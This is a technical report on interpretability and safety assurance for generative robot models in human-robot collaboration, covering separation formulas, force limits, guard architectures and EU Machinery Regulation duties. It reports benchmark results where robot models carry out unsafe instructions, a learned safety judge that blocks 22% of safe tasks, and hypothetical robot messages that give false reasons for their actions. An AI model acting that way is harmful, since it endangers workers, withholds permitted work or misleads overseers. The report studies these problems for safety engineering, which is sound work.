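# Interpretability of generative models in human-robot collaboration and the explainability requirements for safety assurance

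## Collaborative robots, generative models and safety cases

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot share a space and a task. For example, the robot holds a part while the person fastens it, or both sort objects from the same conveyor belt. Since 2023, developers have increasingly controlled robots with generative models, which are trained to produce text, images or sequences of actions. The behaviour of such a model depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, so an engineer cannot learn why the arm moved left by reading the program code. Interpretability researchers look for those reasons. Safety assurance is the older practice of showing, before a machine goes to work, that its risk is acceptable. The two fields overlap when the argument that a robot is safe depends on why its model acts as it does.

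For decades, factories avoided most of the difficulty of showing that robots are safe by fencing them off. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) pointed out that the owner of a fenced robot only has to show that the fence works, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot's own technology is safe. A collaborative robot, or cobot, works without a fence. They also identified a problem with the guidance then in preparation, which assumed that assessors would have the finished hardware, software, workplace and task, and could foresee every hazardous condition. That assumption fails for a robot that learns new tasks on the job, and arguably also for one that accepts any sentence as an instruction.

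### Three jobs for a generative model

A generative model can write a plan or a program, which ordinary software then carries out. *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*, published by the Chinese business site 钛媒体 in October 2026, describes one such case. It cites the founder of MicroFactory, an automation start-up, who said that in a customer project general-purpose language models generated the control scheme and a dedicated program ran the job. This arrangement is attractive for safety assurance because a person can read and test the program before the robot moves, even if the model's reasons for writing it that way remain unclear.

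A model can also produce the robot's movements directly from camera images and an instruction. Such a model is usually called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

The model can also advise a person, who then acts on its answer. It might read a gauge, judge whether a step succeeded or suggest why a grasp failed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists success detection and instrument reading among the measured abilities of its robot reasoning model. In this role, the model can cause harm by giving someone a false belief, as when a wrong reading leads a worker to reach in at the wrong moment.

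The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) divides robot models into planners, controllers and integrated models that do both. Products often pair a planner with a controller. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses one model to analyse instructions and camera video and plan the actions, and another to generate the movement commands, according to UA.News (*Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*). An explanation of the plan may therefore not explain the movement.

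### The handover example

This report uses one hypothetical example throughout. A robot arm with a two-finger gripper stands at a workbench where a worker assembles pump housings. She asks aloud for a bracket, a screwdriver or a short knife for trimming metal edges as she needs them. A VLA uses images from one camera above the bench and another on the arm's wrist to control the arm, which picks up the item and brings it to her hand. The VLA can also describe its next step in a line or two of text. A separate safety controller with its own sensors enforces limits on speed, force and distance, and overrides any movement that would break them.

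The arm might swing towards her face, let go of a heavy bracket too early, or present the knife blade first.

### How a VLA turns an image into a movement

The design goes back to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. As Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* recounts, Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to output robot actions. The RT-2 models had billions of parameters (the learned numbers), up from 35 million in their predecessor, RT-1. In one test, the researchers put a can of cola on a counter with photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although the robot data had never included her, because the model could apply what it had learned from the internet to the robot's movements. This ability makes VLAs appealing, but it also means that engineers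 cannot list in advance the associations an arm may act on.

Suppose the worker says "pass me the knife". The software cuts each camera image into small patches and converts every patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It also splits the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts those into vectors, often adding the current angles of the arm's joints. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then passes all these vectors through many layers. In each layer the vectors exchange information, so the vectors for the word "knife" and for the patches showing the knife can affect each other. The numbers inside these layers are the model's internal activity. The last stage converts that activity into an action, typically a small change in the gripper's position and angle, plus a command to open or close. Conventional motor control carries out the action,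 the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Designers build that last stage in two main ways.

The first treats movement as a kind of text. The designer divides the range of each movement into bins and gives every bin a token. If the gripper can move between 5 cm left and 5 cm right in one step, 256 bins make each bin about 0.4 mm wide. The model then predicts the action token by token, as a language model predicts words:

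p(a₁, …, aₙ | images, instruction) = p(a₁ | images, instruction) × p(a₂ | a₁, images, instruction) × …

Here a₁ might stand for the sideways movement and a₂ for the forward one. The model PhysBrain 1.5 uses this approach. It encodes written answers, gripper movements and visual targets as discrete sequences and learns to predict the next token in all of them (summarised in Le Fil Robotique, *PhysBrain 1.5*, 2026).

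The second way produces continuous numbers, with no bins. A network that simply predicted the average of its demonstrations would run into trouble: if half the demonstrators went left around a vase and half went right, the average goes through the vase. Diffusion and flow matching avoid this by starting from random noise and shaping it into one particular movement. In diffusion, the network learns to estimate the noise that the trainers mixed into a demonstrated action, and at run time it removes noise over several steps. In the common form of flow matching, the trainers blend a demonstrated action a with random noise ε,

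x = (1 − t)·ε + t·a, with t between 0 and 1,

and train the network to output the direction a − ε, given x, t, the images and the instruction. At run time the software draws fresh noise, computes the direction, moves x a small way along it and repeats, perhaps ten times. The result is often a "chunk", a short run of future movements that the arm carries out before the model looks again. π0, the first general model from the American company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching.

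The choice between action tokens and flow matching affects how easily an engineer can later explain a robot's action. A model with action tokens assigns a probability to every bin, so the engineer can see which alternatives came close. Because a flow-matching model doesn't list these probabilities, the engineer has to draw many samples and look at their spread. Its output also depends on the starting noise, so the same scene can produce a different path on a second run unless someone recorded the noise. Token models have a milder version of this problem when the software samples tokens according to their probabilities.

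### How close these models have come to people

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 to partners on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), a humanoid running the model worked on live production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bins and laying them in trays in the order each car needed. Google DeepMind's own figures are a 96% success rate in what it calls a pilot and a 43% rise in safe task completion in its evaluations with people nearby. The 96% measures sorting rather than conduct around people, and the 43% rise does not show how often the robot still failed.

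Physical Intelligence has spread its models more widely. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that one partner uses them to fold washing at a San Francisco laundry and that another partner is a warehouse packing firm. 中村 also notes that each customer must still do its own checks on site and plan for failures. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) adds that most of the applications it shows ran on cloud-hosted models, and that some had trouble with network connections. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on cloud servers, with some delay. A protective stop cannot wait for a network, which is one reason to keep the safety controller separate and local.

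Figure, which makes humanoid robots, is a third case. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes that were not part of its training. An earlier Figure robot spent about 1,250 hours loading sheet metal at a BMW plant in 2025. BMW's account of that pilot mentions extra safety barriers and partitions, a return to physical separation.

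Kube and colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, judged 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use. They found maturity "limited and uneven", with even the best models meeting only a fraction of the criteria. A language model helped to make the judgements, which the team checked against experts, so the individual scores deserve some caution. Newer models have appeared since. The overall finding is still consistent with the deployments, in which VLAs do paid work in real workplaces but there is little public evidence of how they behave within arm's reach of a person. The handover example goes somewhat beyond documented practice.

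### Hazards, safety functions and the safety case

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving towards a worker's face. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) base their method on ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machinery. The method has three steps: identify the hazards of each use, evaluate the risks, and reduce those that are too high.

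The reduction in risk often comes from a safety function, which is a control-system function whose failure would raise the risk of harm. A protective stop is the standard example. The safety controller is the separately assured part of the robot that carries out these functions regardless of the generative model's commands. Some designs also put a filter between the model and the motors. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that change a learned command as little as possible while keeping contact forces within bounds.

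The component that protects people can be hard to identify. Google reports that its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. To a bystander, this looks like a protective stop. If the safety case relies on the generative model to stop the robot, the model is performing a safety function, and the safety case must include evidence that it does so reliably. If a separate controller would have stopped the robot anyway, the model's halt is an extra precaution that the safety case does not need.

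That argument, written down, is the safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Adigun and colleagues use the broader term "assurance case" for the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For the handover it might begin like this:

- Claim: the arm does not strike the worker's head during a handover.
- Argument: the safety controller detects her position and stops the arm before contact, whatever movement the VLA requests.
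- Evidence: measured stopping distances at full speed and load, and test records for the sensors and the controller.

None of the three lines depends on understanding the VLA. If the claim were instead "the arm presents the knife handle first", the argument would have to cover what the VLA recognises and how it responds, because the controller has data on speeds and distances but not on handles. Safety engineers call this kind of danger, which depends on what objects and instructions mean, a semantic hazard.

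Testing can support such a claim up to a point. Adigun and colleagues simulated a robot arm and a person at a conveyor belt, with a neural network detecting the objects and the person's hands. A search algorithm varied the conditions to provoke failures. When the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, the simulation produced a breach of the safety zone around the arm. This test identified a condition under which the system fails, but not what in the scene misled the network. The paper proposes using explanations to find that out, so that engineers can decide whether to retrain the network or restrict the workplace.

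### Interpretability, explanation, transparency, faithfulness

Suppose the arm pauses halfway to the worker and a screen shows "waiting for your hand to open". This message is an explanation, which is a statement, picture or measurement offered to a particular person as the reason for a model's behaviour. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what caused the output. The message is faithful if the closed hand caused the pause, but unfaithful if glare on the wrist camera caused it, however sensible the message sounds.

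Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it produced an output, so it depends on both the model and the person. Transparency is access to information about the model. A manufacturer that hands over its training records, model weights and logs has been transparent, but the people who receive them may understand no better why a robot paused.

Authors do not keep to these meanings. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the written thinking of an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, makes its decisions "more transparent in natural language". In the vocabulary above, this thinking is an explanation, and whether it is faithful is a separate question. Kube and colleagues include "explainability generation" among the possible outputs of a planning model, but the interpretability challenge they describe concerns how a model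 acquires and represents knowledge. For Adigun and colleagues, an explanation traces a network's mistake to physical features of the workplace. A reader should ask what a supplier means by any of these words before accepting the supplier's document as evidence.

### Who needs to understand the model

Four people have a stake in the handover arm, and they want different things from an explanation. Specifying who is asking for one resolves much of the disagreement.

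| Person | Decision to make | A question they would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | What to change, restrict or test | What in the scene makes the model turn the knife handle first, and when does that fail? |
| Independent assessor | Whether to accept the safety case | How do you know this explanation matches what caused the movement? |
| Worker | Whether to reach for the item now | What is the arm about to do? |
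| Accident investigator | What caused the injury and how to prevent another | What did the model receive and produce in the seconds before contact, and why that movement? |

An engineer can spend a week studying a map of the model's internal activity, but a worker has perhaps a second, so the best explanation for her may be nonverbal. Eder and colleagues suggested that people would expect a robot with a head and eyes to look towards a source of danger, as a human colleague would. Such a glance could help the worker keep her hand back, but it would do little for the assessor, who needs to know whether the robot's gaze is connected to what the model is about to do.

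## Deciding which safety claims depend on understanding the model

A safety engineer does not need to understand the VLA to address most hazards at the handover bench. One way to find the exceptions is to imagine replacing the model with a program that always requests the most harmful movement, and to ask which injuries the safety controller would still prevent. The safety argument for those injuries can leave the model out. The remaining hazards need a change to the task, another safeguard or a claim about the model itself.

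### Keeping the arm away from the worker

Suppose the worst-case program swings the arm at the worker's face. The controller can prevent the blow through speed and separation monitoring, which slows the arm as a person approaches and halts it before the two can touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple version with a laser scanner. The scanner measures d, the smallest distance between the person and the robot, and the controller multiplies the arm's normal speed by a factor s(d):

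- s(d) = 0 when d is at most d₀
- s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀) when d lies between d₀ and d₁
- s(d) = 1 when d is at least d₁

The rule uses neither instructions nor the model's output, so the protection it gives the worker does not depend on how well the model performs.

How much distance does she need? The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. ISO has since built it into the 2025 edition of its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe. With the terms as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) lists them, the protective separation distance is

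Sₚ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is how far the person travels, at speed vₕ, while the robot reacts (Tᵣ) and stops (Tₛ). The second is how far the robot travels, at speed vᵣ, before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or foot that enters the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

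Say the handover arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and then needs 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop. The three allowances add up to 0.3 m, and the worker walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification assumes when nothing monitors how fast she is moving. Then

Sₚ = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 m

She walks more than half of that distance herself, so a fast arm that stops quickly can sometimes work closer to people than a slow one. Before any allowance for intrusion or for error in the person's position, the same formula gives 0.236 m for an arm in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) that moves at 5 m/s but stops within a tenth of a second.

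The calculation assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, which is a walking speed. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning devices such as light curtains, uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, and at that speed the calculated distance becomes 1.6 m. The calculation also assumes that the robot stops in the same way regardless of the model's output. A bench arm with brakes should do so, but a walking humanoid has to keep its balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that such a robot's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and the phase of its stride, and it claims no certified safety level for the complete machine. If a learned model keeps the robot upright during a stop, the separation argument depends on that model.

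There is a more basic problem with the handover, which is that the worker wants the bracket in her hand and not 1.4 m away. Slowing down helps only so far. If the arm brakes at a constant rate a, the formula can give the highest speed the controller may allow at each distance S. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives it as

v_max = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² − 2a(C − S)) − aTᵣ − vₕ

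where C now stands for all the allowances together. The handover arm brakes at 2.5 m/s². It may therefore move at 1.0 m/s when she is 1.4 m away and at about 0.6 m/s when she is 1 m away, and it must stand still at 0.46 m. Better sensing narrows the gap. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), systems that continuously measure a person's pose, and calculate everywhere that person could reach, can keep working at about 0.2 m. That is still too far away to put a bracket in someone's palm.

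### Limiting the force of contact

For the last stretch, the controller has to allow contact and limit how hard it can be, which engineers call power and force limiting. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the standard separates contact that clamps a body part, such as a hand trapped against the bench, from contact that pushes it aside. Force limits mostly matter for large, blunt surfaces such as the robot's arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. In the 2016 specification, the force limit for clamping a hand was 140 newtons, compared with 65 for the face.

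The controller can limit force without knowing what the gripper is carrying, but it can't do the same for pressure, which also depends on the contact area. A push of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, is mild when it spreads over 10 cm² of padded gripper, at 2 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through a knife edge 2 cm long and 0.05 mm wide produces 2,000 newtons per square centimetre.

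### How rarely a safety function may fail

A safety claim that relies on stopping the robot needs a highly reliable stop. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Level d allows between one and ten dangerous failures per ten million hours. IBF Solutions lists level d as the default for a protective stop and for the reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to 250 mm/s or less. It lists level c for the emergency stop. A designer may depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment.

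At the highest failure rate that performance level d allows, one arm running day and night would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. For a conventional controller, engineers can support such a figure with failure data on its parts, its duplicate channels and its self-tests. If a safety case relies on a generative model to stop the arm, the model has to meet the same target, but its developer has no comparable evidence.

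Testing alone is more practical for a workshop robot than for an aircraft, but it gives limited assurance. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) offers the rule of thumb that, with no other information, n hours without a failure give roughly even odds of another n hours without one. For aircraft, where the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, that means about 115,000 years of testing. The robot's target is a thousand times less strict, and a hundred arms could log the required million hours in about 14 months. Even if none failed, the record would give only roughly even odds of another million hours without a failure, and it would apply only to one version of the model in conditions like those of the test.

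### What distance and force cannot cover

The worst-case program could obey all these limits and still hurt the worker. It could hand her the knife slowly and gently, but with the blade pointing at her. If the bench also held two similar bottles, the program could bring her a solvent instead of the mild cleaner she asked for.

The best evidence that real models apply their skills to dangerous requests comes from *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which pairs safe tasks with unsafe "twins" that need almost the same movements. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. Doing the safe task shows that the robot has the motor skill, so if it also does the unsafe one, its skill has carried over to a dangerous request.

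A robot might also fail at the unsafe task because it is clumsy, which could be mistaken for good judgement. The team therefore recorded three stages: an attempt, when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object; a commitment, when the robot reaches a position from which the harm is imminent; and completion. They trained four VLAs on safe demonstrations only and tested them on ten pairs from a collection of 51 scenarios. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones in simulation, and it reached the commitment stage in 61% of the unsafe runs. Counting only completed harm would have missed nearly half of the runs that reached commitment.

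The pattern held on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a child. π0 completed 89% of the permissible handovers to the "baby" and 82% of the hazardous ones. Across five kinds of task, completion rates averaged 46.0% for safe instructions and 39.6% for unsafe ones.

Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, adding demonstrations of refusal to the training, cut unsafe completions on the real arm to 0.4% and left safe performance about the same. The drop is impressive, but the demonstrations shared the tests' scenario structure, so it is little evidence of how the robot would handle a hazard that nobody thought to include. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered where the safe and unsafe versions looked alike. The second remedy was a separate vision-language model that could block the robot before it committed. This judge caught 77% of unsafe scenarios on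 average across the hazard categories. It caught 93% of those that could injure someone, but also blocked 22% of the safe scenarios in that category. It caught none of the unsafe scenarios that involved damage to or loss of belongings.

*HazardArena* tests whether a robot carries out instructions it should refuse. It doesn't settle the knife question, because a worker who asks for a knife should get one, handle first. An engineer could adapt the method by pairing the knife with a blunt plastic copy of the same shape. If the arm offers both in the same orientation every time, the sharpness of the blade probably plays no part in its choice, and the arm may be offering the handle first more out of habit than because it recognizes a hazard.

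### Guards that check the model's proposals

A more ambitious safeguard checks where a plan could lead before the robot starts to move. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, do this for robots that take their commands from a large language model. They describe the motion as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ, where x is the robot's state, u the command and w a disturbance from a bounded set W. The states the robot could be in then spread from one step to the next:

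Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, uₖ) + w : x in Rₖ, w in W }

The method doesn't require knowing f exactly. The software estimates the sets from recorded movements and makes them larger than the true ones, so that its errors lead to unnecessary caution. If a set overlaps an obstacle, the software adjusts the commands until the overlap disappears. If it can't find a fix in time, the robot keeps to its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. Safety follows by induction, whatever the language model proposes, because the robot starts safe and at every step has either a new safe plan or the old one.

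The method's safety guarantee holds only if obstacles stay still, the robot senses them all instantly, disturbances remain within their assumed bounds, the recorded data represent the robot's motion well enough, and the robot can brake to a standstill in a fixed number of steps. Hafez and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o steering a simulated wheeled robot and a small real car, and they report no collisions for the simulated robot in any of the configurations they timed. The check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, and a walking worker covers 35 cm in 0.22 seconds. They point to other methods for moving obstacles, but even a version that handled people perfectly would guarantee only that the arm stays out of forbidden regions. A person or another system would still have to decide which regions are forbidden, such as the space in front of a blade.

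In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with two gates. A decision gate screens the plan for inappropriate content and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate then enforces physical limits on each command. In their hypothetical example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The system recognises the danger and sets a clearance of 1.0 m, rather than the 0.3 m that would be enough for an ordinary collision risk, and the action gate enforces it. A similar system could widen the clearance around an exposed blade.

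This architecture guarantees that no command reaches the motors without passing the gates, but not that the decision gate will recognise the pan or the knife. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a gate built on a foundation model (a large, broadly trained network) may have learned from the same data as the model it checks, and so may fail on the same scenes. They also warn that a large model may respond too late, in which case the action gate would have to be cautious on its own.

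### Does the safety case need interpretability?

People who build guards have a good argument for ignoring the model's reasons. A guard can be simple enough to verify, and the evidence for it stays valid when the developer retrains the model. An explanation could also do harm by persuading the checker to accept an unsafe plan. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) have a language model write plans and explain how each one avoids harm, but they withhold the explanation from the component that judges the plan, so the verdict depends on what the plan does.

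This argument holds wherever the guard can measure the hazard directly. A scanner measures distance, but no comparable instrument measures whether an object is dangerous to hand over. If a second learned model makes that judgement, the assessor's questions about the VLA apply to that model too. Adding more models does not obviously help. Bloomfield and Rushby note that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but that there is no feasible way to establish independence.

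Their own position, which they call the dependability perspective, is much stricter. It requires engineers to have "near-complete understanding" of the behaviour of critical components, meaning why they work, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so their main recommendation is to keep learned components out of critical roles and surround them with simpler guards that people understand. They distinguish systems whose guards use no machine learning, which can support strong claims, from systems whose guards need it to perceive the world. The handover arm's distance monitoring is in the first group, unlike a learned blade detector.

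The best reason for Bloomfield and Rushby's strictness is that understanding a system lets engineers infer more from testing it. When they have well-founded confidence that a system contains no relevant faults, n hours without failure can justify expecting about 10n more, compared with another n for a system they know nothing about. A VLA may not justify the larger estimate. But the standard is so high that no current VLA would meet it, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit to being torn between guards that are assurable but crude and guards that are acceptable but unassurable. They also list explanations among the ways to reduce the trust placed in learned perception. Moreover, a narrow claim about knife handles may not require near-complete understanding of a model with billions of parameters. They would probably reply that a partial account can leave out the mechanism that occasionally makes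 the robot turn the blade around, and that reply is hard to dismiss.

A more moderate view is that a safety case needs interpretability only for semantic hazards, where distance and force limits are not enough. Twin tests show what the model does without anyone having to look inside it, but they cover only the scenes that someone thought to build. An engineer who wants to extend the claim to other lighting, other knives or a cluttered bench needs a reason to expect the model to behave the same way there, and knowing what drives its choice could provide one. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on actions may suppress or bypass safety knowledge that the underlying vision-language model already has, but success rates alone can't establish whether it does.

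This moderate view seems the most defensible of the three, with two changes. First, the worst-case test, not the name of the hazard, should decide which claims depend on understanding the model, because pressure limits depend on what the gripper holds and a humanoid's stopping distance may depend on a learned policy. Second, redesigning the task should come before interpreting the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that no longer needs sophisticated perception because it runs on its own track. The equivalent at the bench is a rigid cover that locks over the blade until the worker releases it, so that even the worst-case program could not present a bare edge. The later section on evidence discusses how far an explanation can support safety claims about the hazards that remain after such redesign.

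On any of these views, it is unsafe to infer that a model will control contact force well because it refuses to hand a knife to a child or writes "placing the bracket gently in your palm". Such outputs are evidence only about its language and perhaps its choice of task. Zhang and colleagues report that such models still "mis-ground force, region, and tolerance constraints" in complex physical contact, meaning that they connect the words to the wrong quantities or places. In addition, a small error in the commanded position produces a large force when the gripper is already pressing on something stiff. For a claim about contact, the survey's definition of safety calls for limits on the size of the force, how fast it rises and its total effect over time. The evidence has to come from force measurements and from a controller that enforces the limits.

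For the handover arm, the sorting comes out as follows. The entries assume that the engineer has tested each covering measure.

| Hazard | Covering measure | Remaining claim about the model |
|---|---|---|
| The arm strikes the worker's face | Separation monitoring during the approach; speed and force limits, and a boundary that keeps the arm below head height, during the handover | None, if stopping does not depend on a learned model |
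| The arm clamps her hand against the bench | Force limits, checked with a measuring device | None for blunt items |
| The gripper drops a heavy bracket early | An interlock that keeps the gripper closed until a sensor detects her pull | None with the interlock; otherwise, that the model lets go only once she has hold of the bracket |
| The arm offers the knife blade first | A locked blade cover | None with the cover; otherwise, that the model recognises the blade and turns it away from her across the permitted range of scenes |
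| The arm brings the wrong chemical | Keeping bottles out of reach, or a barcode check against a fixed list of permitted items | That the model picks the item she asked for, wherever several permitted bottles remain |
| The screen wrongly says that it is safe to reach in | Separation and force limits still apply to the arm | That the message matches the next movement, if her safety relies on it |

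## What law and standards require robots to explain and record

From 20 January 2027, a company selling the handover arm in Europe must comply with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on that date. It includes duties to tell operators what a machine is going to do and why, and to record data on how safety systems reach their decisions. Both duties are narrower than this summary suggests, and it is unclear whether either covers the VLA.

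### Who has to comply

The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, a term that includes both the company that sells a machine under its own name and anyone who builds one for their own use. If the pump factory buys a bare robot arm, adds a gripper and a VLA, and uses the result on its own bench, it is probably the manufacturer.

The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in a laboratory. A trial on a working production line would have trouble qualifying, even if it is called a pilot. Products that reached the market under the old directive before the changeover may stay on sale.

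Annex III lists the essential health and safety requirements. Most apply only where the machine presents the corresponding hazard, so the manufacturer's risk assessment determines which ones apply. If the state of the art doesn't allow a machine to meet an objective, the manufacturer must design it to come as close as possible. This allowance could matter a good deal for explanations, because a manufacturer can plausibly argue that nobody yet has a reliable way to determine what actually produced a VLA's actions.

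### Telling the operator what comes next

The duty to explain is in section 1.1.6 of the regulation's Annex III, under ergonomics. It covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine so that it responds appropriately to people and gives operators an account of its next actions that they can understand. The regulation's example of what this account might cover is "what it is going to do and why".

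An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, which presumably includes the worker who asks the arm for a bracket. A colleague who walks within reach of the arm is only an "exposed person", and this section doesn't entitle him to an explanation. The duty concerns planned actions, so it doesn't require an account of a movement that has already injured someone. Its stated aim is to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress.

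Suppose the screen at the bench shows "turning the handle towards you so the blade can't cut you", but the VLA offers every long object that way round, whether or not it has a blade. The message is comprehensible, but it seems non-compliant, because a false reason doesn't tell the operator why the arm is moving. A more lenient reading would accept the message, and section 1.1.6 provides no test of whether a stated reason is true and no measure of how well the operator must understand it.

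### Two records, mainly for the authorities

Section 1.2.1 requires two kinds of record. The first is a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on the market. This requirement applies to control systems in general, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep the log for five years after each upload.

The second requirement is closer to an explanation. The control system of machinery with self-evolving behaviour must allow data to be recorded on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and each item must be kept for one year after collection.

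Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This section gives the injured worker, her employer and her safety representative no right to see them. The wording does not obviously prevent a manufacturer from keeping a fuller log for its own use, which would be wise for accident investigation. If an authority first asks about an injury 14 months after it happened, the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted the decision data.

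The decision record also covers only systems that ensure a safety function. In the handover example, that is the safety controller, whose decisions an engineer can already reconstruct from its rules and sensor readings. The VLA's choice of how to turn the knife is covered only if turning the blade away is itself a safety function. It may well be, because the regulation's definition depends on whether the function serves a protective measure. If the manufacturer fits a locked blade cover, the VLA's choice has no protective role. Without the cover, the safety case relies on the VLA to present the handle, so it is hard to deny that the VLA is performing a safety function. The claims about the model that remained after the worst-case test in the previous section therefore have legal as well as technical consequences.

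Section 1.1.9 requires the machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration. These requirements are less prominent but may prove more useful in practice, because an investigator who knows which version of the model was running can at least try to reproduce the movement.

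### Whether a frozen VLA is "self-evolving"

Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that need an independent assessment. These include safety components that perform safety functions "using machine learning approaches" and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", and machinery with such systems built in. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that manufacturers of Part A products must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For machinery with built-in systems, the assessment covers only those systems, not the rest of the robot.

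Most VLAs don't learn while they work, because the developer freezes their weights before installing them. The regulation's 38 definitions don't include "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers such models.

A frozen network doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense of the word. Annex III refers to a machine's "learning phase" and requires the manufacturer to consider the foreseeable evolution of its behaviour over its lifecycle, which suggests a machine that changes after delivery. If training before delivery were enough, every machine-learning system would be self-evolving, and "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches".

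Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for a broader reading in which the regulation concerns capability, so a system qualifies if its training gave it the ability to adapt its behaviour, even if its parameters are now fixed. Intertek sells certification and would gain customers from this reading, and in its shorter *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* it says only that such systems "may still be considered" self-evolving. But few deployed systems learn continuously, as Intertek reasonably observes, so Part A covers very little if the narrow reading is right.

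The broader reading also fits the criteria for placing a product in Part A, which include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology. Both problems affect frozen models, which stop learning before deployment. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, mainly discusses frozen models because it considers assuring a continuously learning system infeasible in most cases. It still describes frozen models' decision-making as opaque and says testing alone is unlikely to give enough confidence in them.

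The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, though the broad one seems closer to the purpose. Some designs would make it harder to argue that the machine doesn't evolve. A VLA with frozen weights might store notes on how a worker likes to be handed a screwdriver, so that its behaviour changes over time. A developer might also retrain the model every few weeks on recordings from the bench and install the new version remotely.

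The answer also affects whether the duty to communicate "why" and the one-year decision record apply, because both are limited to self-evolving machinery. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer of an arm with a frozen VLA would not have to give the worker reasons under section 1.1.6, although a frozen VLA is just as opaque to her. Devices that detect people could still need a notified body on this reading. They are in Part B of the same annex, where a manufacturer may certify its own product only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it applies them in full.

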